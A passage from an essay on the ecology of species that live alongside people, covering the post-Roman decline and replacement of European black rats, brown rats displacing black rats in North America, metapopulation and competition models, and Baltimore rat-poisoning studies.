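The restrictions almost certainly caused the drop at the food centres, but nobody knows how many pigeons Singapore lost as a whole. The birds certainly didn't die out there. Malay Mail (2025) reports that a pilot programme begun in June 2024, which cut food waste and deterred people from feeding birds, roughly halved the estimated pigeon population at three locations. Basel had earlier reduced its pigeons from about 20,000 to 10,000 in just over four years by banning public feeding, educating residents and building pigeon lofts. Hunger may not account for all of Basel's decline, because the city used several measures together, but both programmes suggest that a lasting cut in food leaves a smaller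 population, at least for the first few years.

### The black rat after Rome

The largest and longest of these accidents began when the western Roman Empire broke up. People stayed in its former provinces and kept growing grain, but the towns shrank and far less grain moved between them.

Black rats had spread through Europe with the Roman Empire. *Palaeogenomic analysis of black rat (Rattus rattus) reveals multiple European introductions* (Yu, Jamieson et al., 2022) combines the archaeological record with DNA from old bones. Archaeologists find black rat bones from the first to the fifth century throughout Roman territory but rarely beyond its northern borders, which suggests that the rats needed closely spaced towns with grain moving between them by road, river and sea. From the fifth century the bones become scarce. The rats may have disappeared entirely from the northern provinces, including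 Britain, and even in Italy they appear at a smaller share of sites. They remained common until at least the sixth century in the Balkans and Anatolia, where the eastern empire survived.

They returned to the north in the ninth and tenth centuries, at trading settlements such as York, Hedeby in northern Germany, and Birka in Sweden, which was far outside their Roman range. By the thirteenth century they lived in most of Europe. They stayed widespread until the eighteenth century, when the brown rat arrived and began to displace them.

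Black rat remains from the fifth to eighth centuries are rare even at European sites where excavators recovered other small mammals, so poor recovery can't explain the whole gap. It might explain part of it, because archaeologists have little data on animals from this period in many parts of Europe. DNA offers a separate check.

Yu and colleagues sampled 191 ancient rats and recovered complete mitochondrial genomes from 67 of them. The mitochondrial genome is a small piece of DNA inherited only from the mother. They also obtained nuclear genomes from 36 rats. Nuclear genomes come from both parents and hold far more information about ancestry. Of these rats, 15 dated from Roman and early Byzantine times and 21 from the eighth century or later.

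A genetically distinct population of rats replaced the first one in temperate Europe at some time between the sixth and tenth centuries. Nuclear genomes from the region fall into one group from the Roman and early Byzantine period and another from the medieval period onwards, and they sort by place only within each group. If the first population had become scarce and then recovered, medieval rats should instead most resemble the Roman rats of their own area. The earliest known member of the new population comes from Sulzbach in Bavaria and lived between the eighth century and the early tenth.

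The replacement was incomplete. Medieval rats share more DNA with Roman rats from Britain and the Netherlands than with Roman rats from Austria, and in a model of how the populations mixed, about 8% of the medieval rats' ancestry comes from the western Roman population. Some western rats must therefore have survived. Yu and colleagues think France or the Iberian Peninsula, where they had no samples, is a more likely refuge than Britain. The newcomers probably came from southern Europe, where rats had never disappeared. The black rat's range in Europe therefore shrank, and across much of the north-west the species either died out or came close.

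Rats from Buda Castle in Hungary show how easily an archaeologist with only bones could miss such a replacement, since the animals from before and after were all black rats. One from the fourteenth or fifteenth century genetically resembles German and Czech rats of its time. Two from the seventeenth century got only about 18% of their ancestry from the medieval population of central Europe, according to the same model. The Ottomans had occupied Buda in 1541 and may have brought new rats. Three animals are too few to show how complete the change was.

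Yu and colleagues consider three causes for the rats' decline after the Roman period. The first is that towns decayed and the grain shipments that had fed and carried the rats stopped. The second is the Justinianic plague, which reached the Mediterranean in 541, returned for about two centuries and probably killed rats that had no previous exposure to the bacterium. The third is a colder climate from the middle of the sixth century, which would have been hard on a tropical animal. They say their samples are too thinly spread to distinguish between these causes.

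Two pieces of evidence favour the economic explanation. Rat bones become scarcer from the fifth century, before the plague and the cooling began, so neither can have started the decline if the dating is right. The grain weevil followed the same course, arriving in the northern provinces with the Romans, apparently vanishing after them, and returning in the Middle Ages. The weevil cannot fly, lives in stored grain and doesn't catch plague, so its disappearance fits the idea that people stopped storing and shipping grain in bulk. However, cold could have harmed both rats and weevils, and plague could have killed rats that were already struggling. The economic explanation is the best supported of the three, but it is far from proven.

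Yu and colleagues propose next studying rats from after the mid-sixth century in parts of the Byzantine Empire where towns survived. If the rats declined there too, plague or cold must have been able to cause the decline without an economic collapse. Of these causes, only economic collapse is a withdrawal of human support, so the answer also affects what the case can prove.

### How a species can vanish while every town still stands

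Rats might have disappeared from Britain after Roman rule ended, even though there were still people, barns and grain. A simple model that the ecologist Richard Levins published in 1969, in a paper about controlling insect pests, shows how this could have happened.

The model ignores how many animals live at each site and asks only whether a site has any. Let *p* be the share of sites that are occupied. Occupied sites lose their populations at a rate *e*, the local extinction rate. Each occupied site also sends out colonists at a rate *m*, the colonisation rate, but a colonist founds a new population only if it reaches an empty site, and the share of empty sites is 1 − *p*. The change in *p* over time is therefore

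*mp*(1 − *p*) − *ep*

The first term counts the sites gained and the second the sites lost. As long as *m* is greater than *e*, the occupied share settles where the two balance, at *p* = 1 − *e*/*m*.

In a region where rats die out locally at a rate of 0.3 a year, from fires, cats or empty granaries, and *m* is 0.6, the share of towns with rats settles at 1 − 0.3/0.6, or one half. Any one town may lose its rats every few years, yet the region keeps them indefinitely. If the trade that carries the rats is halved, *m* falls to 0.3 and the share falls to 1 − 0.3/0.3, or zero. Rats then disappear from the whole region, even though every town is still there and no more dangerous to them than before.

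A town's rat colony is like an animal whose offspring are the new colonies it founds. At a loss rate of 0.3 a year, a colony lasts about three years and four months on average. At the original level of trade, it would found two new colonies in that time if every other town were empty, so it can more than replace itself even when some colonists land where rats already live. At half the trade, it would found only one if every other town were empty. Since some colonists land in occupied towns, the colonies fail to replace themselves.

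Rats can disappear slowly. If they start in half the towns and trade falls by half, then in the model they remain in a fifth of all towns after ten years and in about 3% after a century. Someone who found rats in a few towns decades after the trade declined might reasonably conclude that they had survived the decline. If trade falls by two-thirds, rats are down to 3% of towns in only about twenty years.

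Losing towns has the same effect as losing trade. If half the towns are abandoned and the rats travelling to them die, the remaining towns can't sustain the rat population. In this example, the rats would survive losing 30% of the towns or 30% of the trade, but not both. A moderate decline in both towns and shipping might therefore have been enough to eliminate rats from a province.

These rates are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones for Roman rats. The model also treats all towns as equal and equally well connected, which Roman towns were not. A port so large that its rats never died out could have restocked its neighbours for as long as ships sailed. This may partly explain why rats persisted in southern Europe, where they had lived longest. The model still explains something that a count of barns and people would miss. It also fits corncockle, since cleaning the seed cut the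 colonisation rate to almost nothing while the fields remained. St Kilda was in effect a single site, and boats were unlikely to bring more house mice once the people had gone.

### When every site fails at once

Levins's model assumes that sites lose their populations independently, so that a fire in one town doesn't affect the rats in the next. If so, even a modest number of sites greatly reduces the risk of extinction. Suppose a species lives at twenty sites, each with a 30% chance of losing its population in any year, and colonists refill the empty ones before the next year begins. The species dies out only if all twenty sites fail in the same year. The chance of that is 0.3^20, or about 3 in 100 billion, so the species would last nearly 30 billion years on average.

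If all the sites also share one danger, such as an epidemic or the collapse of a government, that has a 1% chance each year of wiping out every population together, the expected life of the species drops from billions of years to about a hundred. Its chance of lasting one century is 37%, and its chance of lasting five is below 1%. Having ten times as many sites or making each site safer from fires and cats would make almost no difference, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared danger.

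This calculation shows why the number of places a species occupies can be a poor guide to its safety, although real disasters rarely reach everywhere and seldom kill everything where they strike. A weed growing in a hundred thousand fields is still vulnerable if nearly every farmer adopts the same seed-cleaning machine. Twenty towns that import grain from the same province can all lose that supply in the same year.

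Trade both helped and harmed the black rat. A well-connected town regained its rats quickly after a local loss, but the ships that brought new rats could also bring infected ones. The Justinianic plague started in the eastern Mediterranean and soon reached England. If it killed as many rats as some researchers suspect, it spread along much the same routes that had replenished their populations. Cutting those routes would have slowed the disease but also stopped rats from recolonising towns.

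Rats dwindled or disappeared in Britain and along the Rhine, but the species survived in Italy and around the eastern Mediterranean. When northern Europe began to build towns and ship goods in bulk again, rats from these southern populations could spread north by boat.

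## Generalism and its limits

Generalism, the second of the three traits, probably helped St Kilda's field mice survive after the people left. But biologists use the word for at least four things: a broad diet, a broad range of habitats, flexible behaviour and variation among individuals. A species can have one of these without the others, and each protects a population in a different way.

### Four kinds of flexibility

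A broad diet protects animals when one food fails. A mouse that eats grain and insects can still eat insects after a farmer seals the grain store. It doesn't help if all the foods disappear together. A rat that lives on bread, meat scraps and spilled grain loses all three if the people leave town.

Living in several habitats can protect a population even if none of them is reliable. The population in the earlier example doubles in good years and loses 60% in bad ones, so it shrinks by a fifth every two years. Suppose it lives in both barns and hedgerows, a good year in one is always a bad year in the other, and the animals spread themselves evenly between the two at the start of each year. Half the population then doubles while the other half falls to 40%, so the population grows by 20% a year, although neither habitat could sustain it alone. If good and bad years are equally likely and strike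 the two habitats independently, the population still grows in the long run, by about 3.6% a year. If the bad years always coincide, it shrinks as fast as before.

Flexible behaviour helps a species cope with changes it has never met. Animals that try new foods, or find new ways to reach old ones, can adjust within their lifetimes, without waiting for evolution.

Variation among individuals can protect a population whose members are each quite inflexible. If some mice do well in the cold and others in the heat, a run of hard winters kills many but not all. If the differences are inherited, the survivors' young will also tend to cope with cold. But the same variation means some animals are always poorly suited to present conditions.

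### Evidence from introduced birds and mammals

Birds provide some of the best evidence, because people have released so many species and recorded what happened. *The role of species traits in the establishment success of exotic birds* (Blackburn, Cassey and Lockwood, 2009) uses a meta-analysis of many earlier studies to compare traits that affect population growth, make a species prone to the Allee effect, or help it cope with new environments. The breadth of habitats a species uses had the strongest average effect of the traits analysed, though introduction effort was the most consistent predictor of success. *Global risk assessment for the success of bird introductions* (2009) also reports that habitat use, brain size and the number of founders were enough to predict the outcome of more than 80% of introductions in Europe and Australia.

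By contrast, Wang and Liu (2021), in *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, found that the number of habitat types a species uses had no significant effect on whether it established. They analysed 9,899 successful and 2,370 failed introductions of 247 bird species in 199 countries or regions. They measured flexible behaviour by counting reports, published in 204 bird journals between 1960 and 2018, of a species eating a new food or using a new feeding technique. More innovative species established more often, and only introduction effort had a larger effect. New techniques seemed to matter somewhat more than new foods, although Wang and Liu tested the two in separate models.

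The two results may be compatible. If birds that use many habitats also tend to invent new ways of feeding, a model that includes both traits could attribute the whole benefit to innovation, and Wang and Liu suggest that this may have happened. Their measure of innovation is a simple count of reports, and birdwatchers have more chances to see a common, widespread bird do something unusual. Some species may therefore score highly because they are successful invaders, and the model does not adjust for how closely people watch each species.

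Researchers have often used brain size as a proxy for flexible behaviour. This looks unwise, because Wang and Liu found almost no correlation between brain size and innovation among 144 introduced birds.

The best evidence for mammals concerns variation within species. In *Intraspecific Trait Variation Is Correlated with Establishment Success of Alien Mammals*, González-Suárez, Bacher and Jeschke (2015) compiled records of 511 introductions of 97 species. Of these introductions, 390 (76%) succeeded. They measured how much each species varies in traits such as body weight, litter size and age at maturity by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. Species whose adults vary more in weight established more often, even after allowing for the number of animals released.

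In the model, a release of ten arctic hares, which vary little in weight, has about a 33% chance of success, while a release of ten sika deer, which vary greatly, has about an 88% chance. In the real introductions, hares succeeded in 5 of 11 attempts and deer in 9 of 11. Variation hardly mattered when people released a thousand animals, but four in five releases involved fewer than a hundred. Species whose newborns vary more in weight, however, did worse, perhaps because their mothers are less able to shield their young from bad conditions.

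These figures come from comparing different studies of a species, so they mostly describe differences between populations rather than within one. Ten deer from the same park might all be alike, however much the species varies across Asia. González-Suárez and colleagues cite an experiment with pygmy grasshoppers in which more varied founding groups were more likely to establish than less varied groups of the same size. In mammals, the size of a species' native range also predicted success, while habitat breadth had no clear effect, but the two are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate.

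All of these studies measure establishment, not survival over centuries. Flexibility is probably most useful to animals that have just arrived somewhere new and must live on whatever they find. After two hundred years, a population has already found a way to live there, and its future depends on whether it can keep living that way. A specialist with one dependable resource could then be safer than a generalist with several unreliable ones.

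### Specialists on people

The German cockroach lives in buildings all over the world but in no natural habitat. According to *Cockroaches as Vectors of Pathogens and Antimicrobial Resistance*, only about 30 of roughly 4,500 known cockroach species live closely with people, and the German cockroach depends strictly on warm indoor places. It eats almost anything it finds in a kitchen, so its diet is very broad even though its habitat is very narrow.

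This way of life has lasted for about two thousand years. *Solving the 250-year-old mystery of the origin and global spread* (Tang, Vargo and colleagues, 2024) compared DNA from 281 German cockroaches in 17 countries. It estimates that the species evolved from the Asian cockroach, which also lives outdoors, in India or Myanmar about 2,100 years ago. The German cockroach spread to the Middle East about 1,200 years ago and entered Europe about 270 years ago. Faster transport later carried it around the world, and indoor heating let it settle in places that had been too cold.

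*On the species status of Blattella germanica and Blattella asahinai* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) has since reclassified the Asian cockroach as a subspecies of the German one. If other biologists accept this, the species as a whole has outdoor populations, but the indoor cockroaches still have nowhere else to live.

The German cockroach also challenges the idea that lasting invaders need a lot of genetic variation. *Hierarchical Genetic Analysis of German Cockroach (Blattella germanica) Populations* reports differences of only 0.8% in one mitochondrial gene across 34 populations, and compares this with the similarly uniform black rats that spread by ship. But one gene is a poor guide to the rest of the genome, and the cockroaches had enough variation to evolve resistance to insecticides.

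Bed bugs have a much narrower diet, since they feed only on blood. They originally fed on bats. About 245,000 years ago, one lineage switched to humans, probably starting with Neanderthals, according to Science News' *Bedbugs may have been one of the first urban pests*. Across Europe, bugs from human homes are still genetically very different from bugs that live with bats (Castex, Perrin and colleagues, 2025, *Genetic characterization of the bat and human lineages*).

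Geneticists can roughly estimate the past size of a population from the genomes of its living members. Researchers at Virginia Tech did this for both lineages and found that both shrank at first, which fits the effects of the last ice age (Virginia Tech, 2025). The human lineage began to grow about 12,000 years ago, while the bat lineage has kept shrinking. A Royal Society press release on Scimex, *Bed bugs may have been the first big pest in human cities*, dates the growth to 13,000 years ago and links it to the first cities. But the settlements of that time were small villages, like those of the Natufians.

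Both lineages live on the blood of mammals that return to the same shelter to sleep. They have probably fared differently because people multiplied and bats did not, rather than because one insect is more of a generalist.

Bed bugs can bite animals other than humans, including bats, birds and reptiles, according to *Cimicids of Medical and Veterinary Importance*. This flexibility might have helped them after the Second World War, when people nearly eradicated them in most stable countries. *Unique features of a global human ectoparasite identified through sequencing* reports that they survived in poorer countries and disadvantaged communities, and also with bats, chickens and other animals. But bed bugs from bats and humans are so genetically distinct that bats were probably not the main source of the ones that have since returned to people's homes. The human lineage could survive because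 people had not tried to eradicate it everywhere at once.

A species that specializes in living with people can therefore last as long as people do, provided people don't change the particular thing it needs. Corncockle needed farmers to sow uncleaned seed, and they were glad to stop. Bed bugs need people to sleep in the same place night after night, and German cockroaches need warm rooms with food in them. People are much less likely to give up either.

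### Is the house sparrow a generalist?

House sparrows are generalists in that they breed in both tropical and Arctic cities, eat seeds, insects and scraps, and nest in many kinds of holes. But they depend on people, and in that sense they are specialists.

How generalist the sparrow appears depends on how a researcher counts habitats. Counting farms, gardens and city streets as three habitats would give it a high score, although people maintain all three. Having several habitats helps a species much less if they fail together. British sparrows did benefit from some variety, since they survived in suburbs when some city centres lost them. But none of these places would protect sparrows if people disappeared.

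The word "generalist" suits rats better. *Commensal Rats and Humans* (Puckett, Orton and Munshi-South, 2020) describes brown rats on some Japanese islands that live independently of people, burrowing near the sea and eating mainly fish and molluscs. Rats have also colonised uninhabited islands, but such islands usually have few mammals that compete with rats or eat them. Rats that can live there might still fail in a wood with owls, foxes and native rodents.

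Even a rat's generalism depends on where it lives and what other species are there. Black rats need buildings in northern Europe, and they may grow larger and use a wider range of resources where there are no brown rats, according to *The origins of the domesticate brown rat*.

### How one generalist displaces another

A broad diet protects an animal against the loss of one food, but it is also more likely to overlap with another generalist's diet. The two animals can then end up competing for most of what they eat, whereas specialists on different foods can live side by side without much conflict.

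The standard model of competition, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, gives a condition for one species to eliminate another. Let *K* be the number of black rats a town can support on its own, and *B* the number of brown rats it can support on its own. Each brown rat reduces the room for black rats by some number, *a*. Once brown rats have filled the town, the last few black rats will die out if

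*aB* > *K*

Suppose a town can support either 1,000 black rats or 800 brown rats. If each brown rat takes up the room of 1.5 black rats, 800 brown rats take up the room of 1,200 black rats. The town has room for only 1,000, so the black rats disappear. But the brown rats must first be able to increase in a town full of black rats. If each black rat takes up the room of half a brown rat, 1,000 black rats take up the room of 500 brown rats. That leaves room for 300 brown rats, so their numbers can grow.

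If each brown rat takes up the room of only one black rat, both species survive, and the town settles at 400 black rats and 600 brown. A smaller overlap in food or nest sites could reduce competition to this level. These numbers are invented. Surprisingly, the condition for coexistence doesn't include either species' growth rate, so a fast breeder can still lose to a slower one that competes better, as zebra mussels often lose to quagga mussels.

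### Brown rats replace black rats

The brown rat probably came from northern China and Mongolia, which may explain why it tolerates cold. It began living with people in east Asia during the Neolithic, according to Drexel University's *The Evolutionary History of Rats Has More Holes Than Swiss Cheese*. Puckett and colleagues estimate that it began to spread more widely in the thirteenth century. The brown rat had reached Europe by the eighteenth century, and black rats then dwindled or disappeared in many places.

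Archaeologists have struggled to date the change in Europe more closely. Except for the skull, the bones of the two species are hard to tell apart by eye. Brown rats also burrow, so a recent animal can end up in an old layer of soil. Radiocarbon dating is little help, because it can't reliably distinguish a rat that died in 1700 from one that died in 1900.

North America provides better evidence. Guiry, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *The ratting of North America*, sampled rodent bones from 25 settlements and seven shipwrecks, from Labrador to Texas. They identified the species from collagen, a bone protein whose chemistry differs slightly between species. Of the 311 samples tested, 88 came from black rats and 172 from brown rats.

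The wrecks avoid two of the dating problems, since historians know when each ship sank and rats don't burrow into the seabed. Six ships that sank between 1559 and 1718 yielded only black rats. The seventh, *Le Machault*, a French privateer launched in 1758, had a brown rat on board when it sank in battle off what is now New Brunswick on 8 July 1760. Many reference books had put the brown rat's arrival in North America at about 1775.

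Guiry and colleagues also found brown rats in land deposits from before 1775 in Nova Scotia, Virginia, South Carolina and New Orleans, which is stronger evidence that the species had settled ashore than rats found on ships. The earliest of these deposits dates from 1720–1740. They estimate from the dated finds that brown rats arrived around 1731, but treat this date as tentative because burrowing could have moved some of the bones.

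Black rats had been the main or only rats at these places for about two centuries, and brown rats replaced them within a few decades. Only five of the black rats in the sample definitely date from after 1760. Of 108 rats from after 1800, only two were black. Up to half of those 108 may come from a single market in Montreal, where all 54 identified specimens were brown, but even without the market, nearly all the later rats were brown.

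The replacement was not complete, as black rats survived in at least parts of Virginia and Louisiana. Guiry and colleagues think black rats became too rare in most of the sampled places to appear often in archaeological finds. The sites were all near the coast or busy ports, and most were densely populated, so the bones can't show what happened on remote farms.

### Why the black rats lost

Guiry and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rats' diets. Animals that eat more meat or fish generally have more of the heavy form of nitrogen in their bones. The researchers excluded fishing and whaling stations, where both species could eat unusual amounts of seafood. At the remaining sites, brown rats had more heavy nitrogen than black rats, probably because they ate more animal protein. The difference appeared across many sites, whether or not the two species lived together.

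The diets of brown and black rats also overlapped considerably, so brown rats probably took some of the black rats' food. But brown rats don't seem to have eaten much of the plant food that black rats ate most. In the competition model, partly separate food supplies make it easier for both species to survive, yet black rats disappeared from most of the sampled towns.

Guiry and colleagues suggest that black rats may have needed animal protein to breed well, even though they ate less of it on average than brown rats did. If the most fertile females relied on meat scraps and brown rats took these, black rats might have survived on plant food but had too few young to replace themselves. Nobody has tested this. Brown rats might instead have driven black rats from nest sites, attacked them or eaten them, and changes in the towns could also have favoured one species.

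Another common and plausible explanation is that brown rats are larger and more aggressive, but this doesn't explain why they coexist with black rats in many tropical and subtropical places and on the mild west coast of North America. Puckett and colleagues suspect that the brown rat's advantage depends on climate or habitat, and say parasites or disease may also have played a part. Cold alone can't explain the North American change, since brown rats took over in New Orleans as well as in Newfoundland. The evidence clearly shows that brown rats replaced black rats in such places, but it doesn't show how.

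### The role and the species that fills it

People in Charleston probably had rats in their kitchens in both 1720 and 1820, and might not have noticed that a different species had replaced the black rat. The town could still support rats because people continued to provide the food and shelter they needed.

The same can happen within a species. At Buda Castle, later black rats seem to have largely replaced earlier ones, so the role and the species persisted while the population changed. According to Tang and colleagues, the German cockroach outcompetes about 40 other pest cockroaches indoors, partly because it resists insecticides. A building that has had cockroaches for a century may not have had the same species throughout.

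A new species may not fill the entire role of the one it replaces. If brown rats left some plant food uneaten, other animals could have eaten it instead. Guiry and colleagues also suggest that black rats may have made it easier for brown rats to settle by pushing out native competitors earlier.

Black rats lived in North America's eastern ports for well over a century before brown rats arrived, long enough to count as a lasting population. Some black rats still live in the region, but Guiry and colleagues suspect that many descend from later arrivals rather than from the first population. Genetic studies of living rats could test this.

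## Rapid reproduction and recovery from control

The third trait is fast breeding, which can help a population recover but can also make it crash. House mice, rats and house sparrows all breed fast. A female house mouse can have her first litter before she is three months old and another every month or so while food lasts. Brown rats are slightly slower, and a pair of sparrows often raises two or three broods in a summer.

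### Two theories about small populations

Ecologists have two theories about which animals survive best in small populations. Allen and colleagues call these the "fast advantage" and "slow advantage" models.

According to the first theory, bad luck can wipe out a small population at any time, so the population should grow as quickly as possible. Suppose ten animals arrive on an island, and the population has a 10% chance of dying out in every year that it starts with fewer than 100. If it doubles each year, it passes 100 in four years and has a 66% chance of surviving that long. If it grows by 10% a year, it takes 25 years to pass 100 and has a 7% chance of surviving that long.

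The second theory is based on the fact that fast breeders usually die young, so one failed season can remove most of the population. Long-lived adults can survive a bad year and breed in the next. Breeding in several seasons also spreads their risk, which biologists call bet-hedging. Suppose every season has a 50% chance of killing all of a pair's young. A pair that breeds only once has a 50% chance of leaving no descendants, however large its litter, while a pair that breeds in ten seasons has a chance of about one in a thousand.

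Both arguments are sound, but a species can't easily have both advantages, because energy used on young isn't available for its own survival. Determining which advantage matters more requires data.

### Mammals and birds disagree

The data on mammals mostly suggest that rapid reproduction helps introduced species succeed. Capellini and colleagues had records of 232 introduced mammal species. They had enough data on 149 to test what helps mammals establish, and on 74 established species to test what helps them spread.

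Among the 149 species, those with larger litters established more often. Each extra offspring per litter raised the probability of establishment by about 3.8% in relative terms. A longer breeding life also seemed to help, as the slow theory predicts, but the evidence was weaker. The estimated chance that the effect ran the other way was about 9%, compared with 1% for litter size. Among the 74 established species, those with larger litters were more likely to spread widely, and more frequent litters probably helped too. Introduction effort, which Capellini and colleagues measured by the number of places where people had introduced a species, mattered for both establishment and spread.

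People favoured fast breeders when they chose which mammals to introduce. The introduced species had larger and more frequent litters and longer breeding lives than 346 species that nobody had introduced. Slow breeders are therefore scarce in the sample, which makes it harder to judge how well they would have done.

Capellini and colleagues also tested bet-hedging directly, by asking whether mammals that spread their breeding over many attempts do better, and found no such effect. Allen and colleagues found that amphibians with larger clutches and reptiles with more frequent clutches became established more often.

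Introduced birds, however, did not clearly benefit from reproducing quickly. In *Avian invasions*, Vall-llosera and colleagues, including the ecologist Daniel Sol, studied 2,760 introductions of 428 bird species. Of these introductions, 1,292 succeeded, meaning that the population lasted at least 20 years without declining. Species with larger clutches did worse, and the calculated rate at which a species could multiply under good conditions had no clear effect on success.

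The number of breeding attempts in a lifetime did matter. A bird can make many attempts by living long, raising several broods a year, or both. Species that did both, and species that bred once a year but lived very long, succeeded significantly more often than those with few attempts. Short-lived birds with many broods a year had success rates in between, and the team could not show that they differed from the long-lived ones.

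Growth rate might still matter in the most dangerous cases. When Vall-llosera and colleagues looked only at releases of very few birds, the apparent benefit of fast growth increased, although it was never statistically significant. They also simulated populations that started with two to 100 adults and followed each for a century. Faster growth improved the odds of survival, but mainly when there were few founders.

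The findings for birds and mammals may differ partly because researchers measured success differently. In the mammal and reptile studies, a species counted as successful if it had established anywhere, while the bird study scored each release separately. A fast breeder that established in one place out of ten would count as a success by the first measure but score poorly on the second. Brain size may also explain part of the difference, because birds with large brains for their size establish more often and tend to develop slowly. Once Vall-llosera and colleagues allowed for brain size and the number of birds released, the disadvantage of large clutches was no longer significant.

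Fast breeding therefore probably helps mammals and reptiles survive the first years, but the evidence for birds is weak. Even the bird study's 20 years is short compared with the house sparrow's history, so theory is the best guide for longer periods.

### How growth rate affects a population's lifetime

*Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* (Lande, 1993) calculates how long a population should last if good and bad years make its growth rate vary. In the model, the population grows at an average rate *r* until it reaches the carrying capacity, *K*, where growth stops. The variance of the growth rate from year to year is *V*. The population starts at *K* and counts as extinct when it falls to one individual.

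Fluctuations slow long-term growth, as in the earlier example of a population that doubles in good years and loses 60% in bad ones. In Lande's model the long-run growth rate is *r* − *V*/2. If this is positive, the average time to extinction rises roughly in proportion to *K* raised to a power *c*, where

*c* = 2*r*/*V* − 1

If a species has a *V* of 0.5 and an *r* of 1, its *c* is 3, and ten times as much habitat multiplies its expected lifetime by 10³, or 1,000. If another species has the same *V* but an *r* of 0.3, its *c* is only 0.2, and the same increase in habitat multiplies its expected lifetime by 10^0.2, or about 1.6.

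The figure of 1.6 applies only to very large populations. Lande's fuller formula for smaller ones gives the slow species a lifetime of about 160 years with a *K* of 1,000 and about 350 years with a *K* of 10,000, which is 2.2 times as long. The method also assumes that *r* is well below 1, so the fast species is outside its range. But *c* depends only on the ratio of *r* to *V*, so a species with an *r* of 0.1 and a *V* of 0.05 also has a *c* of 3, and the method works well for that species.

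If *r* is less than half of *V*, the long-run growth rate is negative and extra habitat barely extends the population's survival. With a *V* of 0.5 and an *r* of 0.2, making the habitat ten times larger adds less than 50 years, whatever the habitat's original size.

Some ecologists had earlier concluded that a population's lifetime always rises more slowly than the size of its habitat, so only huge populations could last long in a variable environment. Lande traced this conclusion to an assumption that made long-run growth negative, and pointed out that few species would exist today if that assumption were generally true. When *r* is greater than *V*, lifetime rises faster than habitat size, and even a modest population can last a very long time.

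These terms make the two theories about small populations easier to reconcile. Fast breeding helps only if the growth rate is large relative to its fluctuations. If a species breeds twice as fast as another but its growth rate also has twice the variance, *c* is the same for both, and extra habitat multiplies their lifetimes by about the same factor. The slow theory is in effect a claim that fast breeders often have a *V* large enough to cancel their advantage.

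Lande also modelled sudden disasters. If each one leaves only 13.5% of the population alive, the survivors need two years to regain their former numbers at an *r* of 1, and almost seven at an *r* of 0.3. If such a disaster struck every four years on average, the faster-growing population would recover between most of them, while the slower-growing one would dwindle away.

The model can produce unrealistically long lifetimes because, like the earlier calculation for twenty independent sites, it leaves out dangers that affect every place at once. With a *K* of 1,000, the fast species in the first example would last more than 400 million years under the model.

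### How speed can cause a crash

Lande's model also has no overshoot, because growth stops exactly at *K*. Real animals can keep breeding for a while after they have become too numerous. The fisheries biologist Bill Ricker published a simple model in 1954 that allows for this. If *N* is the population now, its size in the next generation is

*N* × exp(*r*(1 − *N*/*K*))

Here "exp" means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. When *N* is small, the population multiplies by almost exp(*r*) each generation. It stays the same when *N* equals *K* and falls when *N* is above *K*. The number of young depends on how crowded their parents were, so the population responds to a shortage one generation late.

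In the table below, a population with a *K* of 1,000 starts at 333. *r* is 0.5 in the slow case and 3 in the fast case. At an *r* of 3, a small population grows about twentyfold each generation.

| Generation | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 333 | 333 |
| 1 | 465 | 2,463 |
| 2 | 608 | 31 |
| 3 | 740 | 560 |
| 4 | 842 | 2,096 |
| 5 | 912 | 78 |

The slow population climbs smoothly towards 1,000. The fast one overshoots to about 2.5 times *K* and then falls to 3% of *K*, although its surroundings have not changed. It rebuilds within two generations and crashes again.

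A mouse population spread across a large region can survive such a crash, as the Australian mouse plagues show. But in a barn that can support 20 mice, the modeled population falls to 0.6 mice, so an isolated colony would probably die out.

Few mammals multiply twentyfold in one generation, but a population with a modest growth rate per generation could still overshoot *K* badly. According to Strayer and colleagues, overshoot depends on how quickly a population returns to *K* after a disturbance compared with the delays in its response. Those delays can be longer than a generation. If mice breed for months on a grain harvest that later runs out, several generations can pass before the shortage takes effect.

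It is less clear how often real populations die out this way. *The route to extinction in variable environments* describes model populations that go extinct directly from high numbers. The paper notes that such extinctions seem "unnatural", so either the model or our intuition must be wrong. It adds that suitable data are scarce. Ricker's model also exaggerates crashes in one respect, because it assumes crowding affects all animals equally. In practice, the strongest often take the remaining food and survive.

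### Poisoning rats in Baltimore

The many attempts to exterminate rats provide evidence about how populations recover. Some of the most informative took place in Baltimore in the 1940s, where scientists at Johns Hopkins University developed a new rat poison, ANTU, and then studied why the effects of poisoning didn't last.

The rat poison ANTU sharply reduced the number of rats, but numbers rose again over the following months, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Researchers including the ecologist David Davis found that after each reduction, the pregnancy rate among the remaining rats doubled within a couple of months. With fewer competitors, each survivor had more food and shelter.

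Rats almost never moved from one city block to another, according to the History News Network, so most of the recovery must have come from breeding. Bentley, Bathard and Riley measured recovery after poisoning in eight British sewer systems. In three of them, rat numbers grew by about 3% a week, an increase the researchers attributed entirely to breeding and considered typical for sewers.

A growth rate of 3% a week multiplies a population by about 4.6 in a year. At that rate, rats would need about nine months to recover from a campaign that killed 69% of them, and about two years to recover from one that killed 96%. Recovery would take somewhat longer in practice, because growth slows as the population nears *K*. A city that poisoned its rats once a year would have to kill nearly four-fifths of them each time to stop a small population from growing.

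In 1952, Davis compared poisoning with a different approach in *A Perspective on Rat Control*. A skilled technician put warfarin, a poison that was new at the time, in three Baltimore blocks. Rat numbers fell by 96% and recovered slowest in the block with the fewest rats, and they fell by 85% in the second block. In the block with the most rats, they fell by only 69% and soon returned to their original level.

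In other blocks, the city made landlords and tenants remove the rats' food and shelter. Health inspectors began work on one block in April 1948. Landlords and tenants there repaired floors, cemented cellars, fixed plumbing and cleaned yards, and the rats eventually disappeared. In a second block, which police inspected less thoroughly, rat numbers fell less. A third block had no improvements until January 1950, so it served as a comparison.

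Davis attributes the difference to the number of ways each method works. Poison raises the death rate but leaves more food for the survivors. Removing food and shelter also raises the death rate, but it lowers the birth rate too and makes the remaining rats easier for predators and people to kill. In the terms used earlier, poison reduces *N*, while removing food and shelter reduces *K*. A fast-breeding species can quickly make up a fall in *N*, but breeding fast doesn't help it recover from a fall in *K*.

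Davis's experiment was small, with one block for each level of repair, and the blocks may have differed in other ways. The History News Network also reports that rat numbers tended to settle well below what the food on a block could support. John Calhoun, another member of the group, suspected that the rats' social behaviour kept their numbers down. Shelter could also have been scarcer than food. Either way, the results fit the losses of sparrows in Denver and pigeons in Singapore.

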